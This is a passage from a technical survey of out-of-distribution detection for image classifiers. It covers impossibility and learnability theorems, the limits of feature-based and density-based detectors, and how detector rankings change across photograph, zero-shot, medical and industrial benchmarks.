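
The result in the top row holds whatever rule the algorithm uses. Suppose the known inputs are spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1 and the algorithm decides after 1,000 samples. In a second case, the line has a gap one millionth wide, and all the outliers are at a point $y$ inside it. The chance that any of 1,000 samples from the full line falls in the gap is at most 0.1%, so the algorithm will nearly always do the same thing in both cases.

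If the algorithm accepts $y$ with probability $q$, its expected loss with the gap is at least about $\pi q$. Since the gap might be anywhere, it could reduce this loss by accepting every point less often. But on the uncut line it would then reject a share $1 - q$ of known inputs, for an expected loss of $(1-\pi)(1-q)$. The larger of these two losses is smallest at $q = 1 - \pi$, where both are $\pi(1-\pi)$. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower expected loss for every pair of non-overlapping distributions. At a base rate of 1%, this bound is 0.0099, while accepting everything gives an expected loss of 0.01.

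In this example, rules that accept the whole line except for one point would be enough to handle every case, and the collection of these rules has a VC dimension of 1. Garov and Chaudhuri use this example to disprove the 2022 paper's conjecture that detection is learnable if the collection of rules is simple enough for ordinary classification and contains a good rule for every domain.

For a learner on a line, requiring a minimum distance between outliers and the known support removes the problem, because outliers can no longer lie in tiny gaps. If every outlier is more than $\tau$ from the support, the algorithm can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example.

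Suppose the known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the training examples are 0.4, 1.1, 2.5 and 3.8. The detector accepts everything from −0.1 to 1.6, from 2.0 to 3.0 and from 3.3 to 4.3. It rejects known inputs in the two gaps between these intervals, which gives a false-alarm rate of 17.5%. A fifth example at 1.9 would close the first gap and reduce the rate to 7.5%. The outliers are all below −0.5 or above 4.5, so the detector rejects all of them with either four or five examples.

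The guarantee depends on choosing the right distance. If outliers can come within 0.2 of the known inputs, the detector will accept an outlier at 4.25. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.1 would prevent that, but with the original four examples the detector would reject 80% of known inputs.

Garov and Chaudhuri calculate a sufficient sample size by dividing the known range into cells so small that one example covers its whole cell. Here the range is 0 to 4, and eight cells of width 0.5 are enough. By their argument, about 810 examples guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, however the known inputs are distributed within that range.

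The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of dimensions $d$. For known inputs that lie within a diameter $R$, the theorem bounds the number of cells by $(2\sqrt{d}\,R/\tau)^d$. With $R/\tau = 8$, as on the line, that is about $10^{17}$ cells in ten dimensions, and a network's features often have hundreds of dimensions. Real features probably occupy a much smaller region than the bound allows for, but the theorem gives no practical sample size for them. The rule closely resembles the nearest-neighbour detector, which Fang and colleagues report is consistent under a minimum distance when the input space is bounded and closed.

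Without a limit on the range, no fixed sample size is always enough, because 1,000 examples can't cover 2,000 widely separated clusters of known inputs. But the algorithm can estimate the range from an initial sample and then calculate how many more examples it needs, so detection is still non-uniformly learnable. For a target of 5% error with 95% confidence, about 150 initial examples are enough to find a range that very probably contains at least 97.5% of the known inputs.

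**Smooth and convex distributions.** A smooth density cannot change faster than a known rate. If outliers have a smooth density that is zero throughout the known region, few of them can lie just outside it, so accepting a narrow margin around each training example adds few missed outliers. If the known inputs have the smooth density, few of them lie near the edge of their region, so the detector can limit what it accepts to the areas where they are common. Either assumption allows outliers right next to the known region, so these results cover some near-OOD cases.

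Convexity helps less. On a line, the detector can accept everything between the lowest and highest training examples. But in a plane, almost all known inputs might lie on the edge of a disc. The region enclosed by any finite number of examples would then exclude nearly all of the edge, where most new known inputs fall. Requiring the known inputs to have a probability density rules out this case, because the edge of a convex region has no area.

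### What classifiers learn from known classes

Most practical detectors rely on outliers producing unusual features or logits in a classifier, rather than on an explicit assumption about distance or smoothness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such detectors test whether an input's features or logits are unusual, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. An outlier can have ordinary features and be labeled with high confidence, because training a classifier only to tell known classes apart does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from anything else.

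In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 with 95% accuracy. The outliers were dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of known images and outliers together, then tested it on new images from the same sources. Even after training on outliers, it could not clearly separate the harder ones from the known images. On the outlier set ImageNet-OOD, the remaining error was still more than 5% for a large DINOv2 network pretrained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a linear classifier only approximates the best possible detector, and a curved boundary might separate the features better.

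They also tested how much detection depends on choosing the right features. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which features vary most. Using outliers to choose how many of these directions to keep improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But on one of the networks, a number that worked well for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals. This problem is similar to the one with snowploughs and quad bikes, but less extreme. Lee and Kang likewise found that detectors fitted to one source of outliers lose much of their advantage on another.

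Logit-based detectors failed in other ways. Many ImageNet photographs show several known classes at once, so low confidence in any single label is reasonable. The detectors separated these known images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On striped textures, they did little better than chance. Across 14 networks, they missed more than 60% of outliers on average when set to accept 95% of known images.

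Li and colleagues examined several common remedies.

- **More careful uncertainty estimates.** Bayesian methods and ensembles can measure how unsure a model is about its own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate, even though outliers are as likely as before. In a three-class experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **An extra class for outliers.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then handled bottles and cans well but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.
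- **Outlier exposure.** On CIFAR-10, this improved detection for most new classes but not for MNIST digits. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%.
- **Combining features and logits.** This helped with some networks and outlier sets but gave no consistent advantage.

These experiments show that the failures are real and that familiar remedies don't reliably prevent them, but they don't show that the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed". A score can measure something other than novelty and still rank most outliers correctly, as MSP does in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 tests.

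Li and colleagues recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This probability depends on how the outliers are distributed, which cannot be learned from known inputs alone, so any such method will also need an assumption about outliers. Its designers could, however, state the assumption openly and perhaps choose a better one.

### Limits of density models

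A density model avoids the classifier altogether. It estimates how densely known inputs occur around each point, and the detector rejects inputs where the density is low. The best possible ranking, however, orders inputs by

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)}$$

and the model supplies only the denominator. Ranking by density alone is the same as assuming that outliers are equally likely everywhere.

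Whether a distribution is "equally likely everywhere" depends on the coordinates. Suppose a scaled temperature $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$ among known vehicles. A reading of 0.5 has a density of 1 and a reading of 1 has a density of 2, so the cooler vehicle looks more unusual. If the sensor records $v = x^4$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{v})$. The same two vehicles now have densities of 2 and 0.5, so the hotter one looks more unusual. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio of the known-vehicle density to the outlier density at a given reading does not change with the coordinates, because both are multiplied by the same factor.

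A perfect density model can also be worse at detecting particular outliers than an inaccurate one. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The correct density model ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model with its centre far below 0 ranks larger values as more outlying, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

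If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the correct model's would remain 0.86. The correct model does somewhat worse on one kind of outlier but far better on the other, which is a good reason to prefer it when the operator doesn't know which kind will appear.

Experiments with real features and images also show that a better density model is not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector to ImageNet features, then gradually replaced its estimated covariance with a generic one. The model fit the known features less and less accurately, but detection steadily improved. They also trained density models of several sizes on photographs of faces and tested them with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. Models that fit the faces better did not consistently have higher AUROCs.

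Small estimation errors create a further problem. Suppose a model wrongly assigns 0.1% of its probability to an empty region with one millionth of the volume occupied by known inputs. Its average log density on known inputs falls by only 0.001, which developers would hardly notice. But the empty region's density is now about 1,000 times the average for known inputs, so any outliers there would score as highly familiar. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that minimal errors of this general kind can cause detection to fail even when outliers and known inputs don't overlap. The three thought it implausible that relevant outliers lie where known inputs are dense.

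### The claims a test can support

Every detector built from known inputs depends on some assumption about outliers, and a test can check that assumption only for the outliers it includes. A report of a test result should therefore state which outliers the test covered, including the kinds of object, the viewing conditions and the sensor. For example, an AUROC of 0.90 on snowploughs, cattle and trailers filmed at night by one camera applies to those objects under those conditions, and doesn't support a claim of 0.90 on unknown objects in general.

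Within the stated family, the results can also apply to mixtures in proportions that the team did not test. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate on a mixture is the weighted average of the miss rates on its parts, and AUROC averages in the same way. If the vehicle detector misses 30% of snowploughs, 12% of cattle and 5% of trailers, it will miss between 5% and 30% of any mixture of the three, apart from sampling error. These results don't limit the miss rate on untested types of outlier, such as forklifts.

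A team can also test an assumption directly. If its detector works only if outliers are at least 0.5 from known inputs in feature space, a single outlier at 0.2, such as a snowplough, would refute the assumption that they are. A hundred outliers more than 0.5 away would support it, but only for similar objects.

The impossibility theorems don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular sensor. "Not learnable" means that no algorithm meets the required standard on every domain in a large set, but a road camera may encounter only a few of those domains. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that the theory effectively lets an adversary choose the domain, which doesn't happen in ordinary evaluations, and they expect average-case analysis to give more positive results. The theory is consistent with detectors changing rank between benchmarks, as they sometimes do, but it doesn't predict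 how often this happens.

The positive theorems need the same caution. They describe what some algorithm can achieve with enough data when the assumptions hold, so they don't show that a particular network trained on 5,000 infrared images will work. A guarantee that assumes a minimum distance of 0.5 doesn't apply to a camera whose images of snowploughs are only 0.2 from those of box lorries.

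## Whether detector rankings hold on new image collections and models

The impossibility theorems do not show how often detector rankings change from one benchmark to the next, so researchers have to measure it. This matters because developers who pick from a leaderboard are assuming that a detector that ranks high on photographs will also do well on other images.

### Measuring ranking transfer

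Kendall's rank correlation compares two rankings by counting pairs. If $C$ pairs of detectors have the same order on both benchmarks, $D$ pairs have opposite orders and there are $n$ detectors in all, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 is the average for unrelated orders. Four detectors from the OpenOOD v1.5 results of Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case. The table shows their AUROC on near-OOD outliers.

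| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6% | 71.1% |
| RMDS | 89.8% | 77.0% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 77.4% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% |

All six pairs reverse, so $\tau$ is −1. Among post-hoc detectors, KNN scores highest on CIFAR-10 and ASH scores highest on ImageNet.

OpenOOD reports results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for 19 post-hoc detectors, which make 171 pairs. The order is the same on both datasets for 102 pairs and reversed for 69, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 33/171, or about 0.19. If a developer took two of these detectors at random and chose the one with the better CIFAR-10 result, it would also be the better one on ImageNet about 60% of the time.

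Near-ties explain only some of the reversals. In 47 of the 69, the leading detector is more than one point ahead on each benchmark. Much of the remaining agreement also concerns detectors that few people would choose for ImageNet. Mahalanobis, MDSEns and two other feature-based detectors, Gram and RankFeat, all have AUROCs below 62% there. Without them, 51 pairs keep their order and 54 reverse it, and the correlation is −0.03. (A developer with only the CIFAR-10 results wouldn't have known to drop Mahalanobis, which ranks tenth of 19.)

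But the network changes along with the images, since Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. Their ImageNet-200 results help separate the two effects, because they used a ResNet-18 there too, with the same outlier sets as for the full ImageNet.

| Benchmarks compared | Main changes | Pairs kept | Pairs reversed | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
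| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 | known images, outliers | 116 | 54 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-200 and full ImageNet | number of classes, network | 143 | 27 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 and full ImageNet | all of these | 102 | 69 | 0.19 |

OpenMax and ODIN tie on ImageNet-200. Switching to new images changed the ranking more than switching to a larger network with five times as many classes. The network therefore can't explain all of the reversals, although two ResNet-18s trained on different images also learn different features.

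### The cost of keeping the old winner

If ten detectors score within a point of each other, the correlation can be low without much harm to anyone who picked the wrong one. A developer will usually care more about the loss from keeping a detector, which is how far it falls behind the best detector on the new data. The table gives this loss in points of near-OOD AUROC. TempScale is MSP with rescaled logits.

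| Detector kept | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | Full ImageNet | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| ASH | 15.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 15.4 |
| TempScale | 2.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| MSP | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| RMDS | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Using the CIFAR-10 winner on ImageNet loses 7.1 points, and using the ImageNet winner on CIFAR-10 loses more than twice as many. RMDS doesn't come first on any of the three benchmarks but is never more than 1.2 points behind the winner. That makes it a sensible candidate for a fourth dataset, but it was chosen using all three sets of results, so a developer should expect it to do less well in future than its record suggests.

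A detector's worst-case performance is its lowest score on any dataset. A detector can have a low score without a large loss, because some datasets are hard for every detector. The lowest of RMDS's three scores is 77.0%, on the full ImageNet, where the best detector gets only 78.2%. The loss is more useful for choosing between detectors, but an operator who must keep misses below a limit needs to know the worst case.

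### An early test on 16 dataset pairs

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, argued that the leading detectors of the time were considered state of the art partly because of the datasets each paper used. They compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of known images and outliers, with the same network architecture and standard training settings. They did not use outliers to tune any of the detectors. The AUROCs varied between pairs, as three of them show.

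| Known images | Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 80.7% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 74.3% | 67.6% | 76.0% |

No detector won every time, but the rankings were somewhat more consistent than the paper's title suggests. Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12. It lost to MSP on two pairs, both with CIFAR-100 as the known images. The outliers in those pairs came from CIFAR-10 or the similar STL-10, which contain everyday objects much like the known ones.

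Six of the 16 pairs use the shrunken Tiny ImageNet and LSUN files. Mahalanobis beat both MSP and ODIN on all six, but those wins deserve less weight because the files contain resizing artefacts. On the other ten pairs, it beat MSP eight times and ODIN six times.

The order also depended on the amount of training data. With only the first 10% of the training images in each class, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on three pairs instead of 12. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to its covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. With only 50 training images per class, the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy also fell from 79% to 37%, so its features were probably much worse. Rankings from networks trained on ten times as many images per class may not hold for a vehicle team with a few hundred infrared images per class.

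To explain the reversals, Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets of points in a plane. Each has two known classes that both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule can separate perfectly. They compared MSP on the linear classifier with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point.

In one dataset, the known classes form clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers are around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary runs between the known clusters, and its confidence rises with distance from that boundary. The outliers are further from the boundary than any known point, so MSP gives them all higher familiarity scores than the known points, and its AUROC is 0%. The distance detector's AUROC is 100%. The vehicle classifier makes a similar error when it confidently labels the snowplough a box lorry.

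In the other dataset, the outliers surround the origin, between the two known classes. They are close to the boundary, so MSP gives them low confidence and its AUROC is 100%. Most known points lie on two circles, but one class also has six points around (−0.8, −0.8), about 1.1 from the centre of the outliers. Neighbouring points on the circles are between 1.0 and 1.7 apart, and half of the known points are held back for testing. A known test point can therefore be further from its nearest training point than an outlier is, and the distance detector's AUROC is 32.5%.

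The AUROC here depends even on the choice of distance. Averaging a point's distances to each class separately and taking the smaller average gives 100%, because a few stray points no longer dominate the score. Averaging over both classes together gives 0%, because the outliers lie between the classes, while a known point is far from one class.

### Seventeen known datasets

In a July 2026 preprint, De la Jara and colleagues tested whether detector rankings hold across many more kinds of image. Their detectors are zero-shot, meaning they use no classifier trained on the known classes. Instead, a vision-language model such as CLIP measures how similar the image is to each class name and picks the closest match. These similarities serve as logits.

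Four of the seven detectors are MSP, the largest logit, energy and Mahalanobis. MCM is a version of MSP with a much flatter softmax, and GL-MCM adds a similar score computed on parts of the image. NegLabel compares the image with the class names and also with about 10,000 words from WordNet, a large dictionary database. The table gives miss rates at 5% false alarms for seven of the 17 known datasets. (Random scores would give 95%.)

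| Known images | MSP | Largest logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 68% | 75% | 97% | 61% | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77% | 2% | 21% | 23% | 47% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 22% | 98% | 88% | 0% | 38% |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97% | 40% | 16% | 97% | 96% | 0% | 45% |
| Paintings | 89% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 83% | 90% | 50% |
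| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 68% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (digits) | 35% | 24% | 33% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 70% |

Every detector missed more than 80% of outliers on at least one dataset. NegLabel had the lowest worst-case miss rate, at 89%. Mahalanobis had the lowest average miss rate over 16 datasets, 34.9%, but did no better than random scores on ImageNet. The average excludes a texture dataset whose outliers include textures from the same source.

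The ranking of the seven detectors on ImageNet has a Kendall correlation ($\tau$) of 0.90 with their ranking on ImageNet-200, −0.29 with EuroSAT and −0.43 with CIFAR-100. With seven detectors, reversing one pair changes $\tau$ by about 0.1, so the exact values matter less than the change of sign.

The reversals follow a pattern. Either Mahalanobis or NegLabel has the lowest miss rate, or ties for it, on 14 of the 17 datasets. Choosing the better of the two for each dataset would keep the miss rate at or below 50% on all 17. Most of the misses in the worst cases therefore come from using the wrong detector for the dataset, not from the lack of one that works.

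The choice of outliers makes these results harder to interpret. Most of the known datasets are tested against the same outliers, taken from OpenOOD's ImageNet tests. De la Jara and colleagues did not remove images of known classes from this pool, and they call the tests stress tests, not strict tests of new classes. When the known images are line drawings and the outliers are photographs, a detector can reach a miss rate of 0% by separating the two styles alone. Mahalanobis might do much worse with a different pool, such as drawings of unfamiliar objects.

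De la Jara and colleagues also compared CLIP with two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using the five detectors that need neither extra words nor fitted class averages. They grouped the drawings, paintings and other styles into one unit, which gave 13 units in all. The best detector changed with the model on seven of them.

The losses from keeping CLIP's winner were often modest. On four of the seven units, the largest loss on either new model was below 4 points. It was 6.5 on ImageNet-200, 17.5 on the texture dataset and 20.1 on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects. Counting changed winners therefore overstates the model's effect on most datasets. But a bad choice of detector could still miss far more outliers. On MNIST with SigLIP2, MCM missed 89% of them, while the largest logit missed 10%.

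### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain many of the ranking reversals by two properties of the logits, level and sharpness. Level is the largest logit, which measures how well the image matches its closest class name. Sharpness is the largest logit minus the average logit, which measures how much the best match stands out.

| Image | Bus | Van | Tractor | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
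| Bus | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Cow | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Camper van | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The cow matches every name less well than the bus does, by the same amount for each name. Only its level is unusual, so a detector that uses sharpness alone can't tell it from the bus. The camper van matches all three names well, so only its sharpness is unusual, and a detector that uses level alone can't tell it from the bus.

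Softmax probabilities ignore level, and MCM's flat softmax measures almost exactly sharpness. When the logits are close together compared with the temperature $T$, its top probability for $K$ classes is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\text{largest logit} - \text{average logit}}{K\,T}$$

With $T = 1$, this gives 0.357 for both the bus and the cow and 0.340 for the camper van. For logits this small, the energy score is close to $\log K$ plus the average logit. The camper van has a higher average (0.28) than the bus (0.23), so using the energy score would reverse their order and make the camper van appear more familiar.

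This explanation fits the results on birds and satellite images. The known birds match their class names much better than the outliers do. The largest logit uses this difference and misses only 2%, while MCM discards it and misses 23%. Satellite images match none of their class names sharply, so MCM has little information to use. On ImageNet, most known photographs have one clear match among the 1,000 names and the outliers usually don't, which favours MCM. The explanation is less helpful for paintings, where both kinds of detector do badly.

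The number of classes can change the ranking of detectors even when the outliers stay the same. De la Jara and colleagues drew random subsets of ImageNet's classes and found that the largest logit fell further behind MCM as the subsets grew. One reason is that adding class names can never lower an image's largest logit. A known image already has its own class name to match, but each extra name gives an outlier another chance of a good match. Ten vehicle classes offer far fewer accidental matches than ImageNet's 1,000, and this difference alone may make a ranking from the full ImageNet a poor guide to how detectors rank on the vehicle classes.

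NegLabel adds words for things outside the known classes and gives an image a higher outlier score when it matches those words well. Compared with MCM, it reduced the miss rate by 13.1 points on ImageNet but increased it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on MNIST. Its word selection hardly adapted to the new classes, since between 89.5% and 93.0% of the chosen words were the same as for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues blame WordNet's coverage. The extra words may work well for everyday photographs but help little with images whose differences are hard to name.

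### A detector that combines the evidence

If neither level nor sharpness is enough, a detector can check both. De la Jara and colleagues add them to an existing detector with what they call the Complementary Evidence Guard. It converts the detector's own score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among 1,000 unlabelled known images, then uses the most suspicious of the three. If the cow has ordinary values for the detector's score and sharpness but a level in the lowest 1% of known images, the guard treats it as a 1% case. (The full version also includes level and sharpness measured on parts of the image.)

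Rejecting the most suspicious 5% on each of the three measures could reject up to 15% of known images. Keeping false alarms at 5% overall requires a stricter cut-off on each measure, so adding an uninformative measure makes detection worse. On the ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST tests, weighted equally as three groups, MCM had an average miss rate of 42.6%. Adding level and sharpness reduced it to 30.5%, but adding random noise instead increased it to 54.1%.

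The guard reduced this average by 9.3 to 35.9 points for all nine detectors tested. It also made the choice of detector matter much less. Among five detectors that use only the class names, the gap between the best and worst average shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3.

However, the guard doesn't make every detector reliable. On EuroSAT, MCM's miss rate fell from 99.6% to 65.0%, which is still poor, and the energy detector's rose from 16.8% to 24.1%. The averages are probably optimistic, because De la Jara and colleagues designed the guard on smaller versions of the same five datasets.

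The other two models provide a fairer test, because the researchers fixed the guard's settings before looking at the outlier results. MCM's average miss rate fell by 14.3 points with SigLIP2 and 8.6 with PE-Core, but five of the ten individual results got worse, so the average gain came from large improvements on the rest. A milder version, which gives the original detector two thirds of the weight, improved 110 of 135 results across nine models and never made a result worse by more than about 1 point. Its average gain was only 1.5 points, and De la Jara and colleagues chose the weight after seeing where the full guard failed.

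### How far this applies to trained classifiers

The vehicle system uses a classifier trained on its ten classes, so these miss rates are not estimates for it. Part of the explanation still applies, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits in any network, and a trained classifier can also give one weak match that is still well above the others, or several strong matches at once.

The explanation for energy's very poor zero-shot results on ImageNet doesn't apply to a trained classifier, because its logits usually differ by much more. The snowplough with logits of 6, 2 and eight zeros has an energy of 6.04, almost exactly its largest logit. If all the logits were 100 times smaller, its energy would be 2.311, or $\log 10$ plus their average of 0.008. The zero-shot results are therefore no reason to drop energy from a test of the vehicle classifier.

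Level and softmax confidence also conflict much less in OpenOOD's trained classifiers. On near-OOD outliers, MSP and the largest logit differ by less than 0.8 points of AUROC on each of OpenOOD's four known datasets. Level and sharpness can't explain why KNN drops from first place on CIFAR-10 to fifteenth on ImageNet, since KNN doesn't use logits. The preprint gives good reason to expect rankings to change with the images, but its explanation is mainly about zero-shot detectors.

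### What does carry over

Some rankings are more stable. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran detectors from both fields on out-of-distribution and open-set tests and reported that performance on the two was strongly correlated. Their out-of-distribution tests used CIFAR-10 as the known images and drew outliers from six other collections. Their open-set tests mostly split the CIFAR collections by class.

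The averages for a normally trained ResNet-18 cover 11 detectors. Of the 55 pairs of detectors, 47 keep the same order on outliers from other collections and on the open-set test, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.71. Without the two detectors that come last on both tests, $\tau$ falls to 0.56, but that is still far more agreement than between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in OpenOOD. The top detector again differed between the tests. GODIN, a relative of ODIN, led on outliers from other collections with an AUROC of 97.2%, with Energy second. On the open-set test, Energy led and GODIN trailed it by 4.1 points.

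The two tests share a network architecture and many of the same small photographs, so this is evidence more about new outliers than new kinds of image. Wang and colleagues also tried larger collections with a ResNet-50, where energy and the largest logit were still the two best detectors on average, slightly ahead of MSP. In OpenOOD, the largest logit is at most 3.1 points behind the best post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and the full ImageNet. It is rarely the best detector, but it seems a fairly safe choice for photographs.

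Outlier Exposure raised MSP's average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6% on the small CIFAR-10 tests, but it did worse than ordinary training on new classes from ImageNet and from collections of birds, cars and aircraft. On these classes, ordinary training averaged 84.1%, while Outlier Exposure averaged 80.8% with scenes as training outliers and 71.1% with a large set of web photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute Outlier Exposure's success on the small tests largely to training outliers that resembled the test outliers.

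Training improvements can also transfer. Zhang and colleagues tried six data augmentation methods, which alter the training images. Only AugMix improved near-OOD detection for both MSP and ASH on both versions of ImageNet. The gains ranged from less than 0.2 points for MSP on ImageNet-200 to 4.0 for ASH on the full ImageNet. Averages over three runs leave little doubt that the smallest gain is positive, but it is negligible.

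A public ranking is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist when the new images resemble those in the benchmark. When they don't, even discarding the worst detectors is risky. Mahalanobis did no better than chance on ImageNet at the usual threshold in the zero-shot tests, yet it was the best detector for satellite images.

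## Detector performance on medical, industrial, underwater and military sensors

The satellite result came from a general-purpose model with no training on satellite classes, but a team with a new sensor will usually train a classifier on that sensor's own images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 23 post-hoc detectors on classifiers trained this way for photographs, medical images and industrial images.

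### The same detectors on three benchmarks

The photographs come from OpenOOD. The medical images come from OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark that Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues published in 2025. The industrial images come from ICONIC-444 and show small objects from a sorting machine.

| Known images | Sensor | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG (OpenMIBOOD) | microscope, stained tissue | tissue from domains left out of training | cell samples from the cervix and breast |
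| PhaKIR (OpenMIBOOD) | endoscope, keyhole surgery | other keyhole operations | digestive tract, cataract surgery |
| OASIS-3 (OpenMIBOOD) | brain MRI | scans with strokes or tumours, CT scans | heart and abdominal scans |
| ICONIC-444, four tasks | colour line-scan camera | other foods | glass, stones and other non-food |

Krumpl and colleagues tuned detectors with adjustable settings separately on each benchmark, following that benchmark's validation rules. They also added "extreme" outliers, such as ordinary photographs for the medical tasks, and gave them a third of the weight in every average. The results below exclude the extreme outliers and weight near and far outliers equally, which is closer to what the benchmarks' designers intended.

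Four detectors need a word of introduction.

- MDS++ is the Mahalanobis detector with every feature vector scaled to the same length first.
- Gram checks whether features at several layers of the network are correlated in the way they are for training images.
- Residual is the part of VIM that doesn't use the logits.
- PRISM, which Krumpl and colleagues designed, joins features from early, middle and late layers into one long list and finds the 512 directions in which known images vary most. Its score is $d(x)\,e(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average within those directions and $e(x)$ is the squared length of whatever lies outside them.

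| Detector (AUROC) | ImageNet | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | ICONIC-444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS++ | 86.6% | 79.0% | 61.5% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| PRISM | 85.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 100.0% | 94.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 85.1% | 77.1% | 64.0% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| RMDS | 84.5% | 56.5% | 51.6% | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| Gram | 79.8% | 87.8% | 13.2% | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| KNN | 79.7% | 75.9% | 46.6% | 98.9% | 89.9% |
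| MSP | 77.0% | 68.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Residual | 76.6% | 79.1% | 67.2% | 98.3% | 84.4% |
| ASH (version S) | 71.9% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Energy | 52.9% | 70.7% | 37.3% | 60.6% | 73.4% |
| MDSEns (fitted on outliers) | 55.3% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 92.5% |

RMDS, the most consistent detector on OpenOOD's photograph benchmarks, scores 31 points below Gram on MIDOG. Its good results on several photograph datasets evidently did not carry over to a different sensor.

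MDS++ does much better. Among detectors other than PRISM and MDSEns, it ranks first on ImageNet and OASIS-3, and its largest deficit on the other datasets is 9 points. PRISM seems to do better still, but its lead comes almost entirely from the medical tasks. It trails MDS++ on ImageNet, Gram on ICONIC-444, and even MSP, by 6 points, on the near outliers for CIFAR-100. PRISM's designers ran the comparison, so other groups need to confirm the medical results.

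MDSEns uses real outliers, which the other detectors did not have, to learn how much weight to give each layer. Access to them helped a great deal on medical images but very little on ImageNet.

### How much of the ranking survives

Excluding PRISM and MDSEns leaves 21 detectors, or 210 pairs. The correlations below use each detector's average over a benchmark's near and far outliers.

| Benchmarks compared | Pairs kept | Pairs reversed | $\tau$ |
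|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ICONIC-444 | 165 | 45 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet and OpenMIBOOD | 140 | 69 | 0.34 |
| OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444 | 167 | 42 | 0.60 |

MSP and another softmax detector tie on OpenMIBOOD. For the surgical video alone, the correlation between the detector ranking and the ImageNet ranking is 0.17. In OpenOOD's results, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is only 0.19, even though both are collections of photographs. The comparison is loose because the sets of detectors differ, but a new sensor doesn't necessarily change the ranking more than a new set of photographs does.

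The ImageNet column needs a caveat, because ASH's results differ widely between studies. In OpenOOD, ASH leads the post-hoc detectors on the full ImageNet, with 78.2% on near outliers and 95.7% on far ones. With the ResNet-50 that Krumpl and colleagues used, one version of ASH gets 36.0% and 30.0%, and the other gets 68.0% and 75.8%. Zhang and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, so the most plausible explanation is that the two groups downloaded different trained weights. A network's training recipe affects the activations that ASH adjusts.

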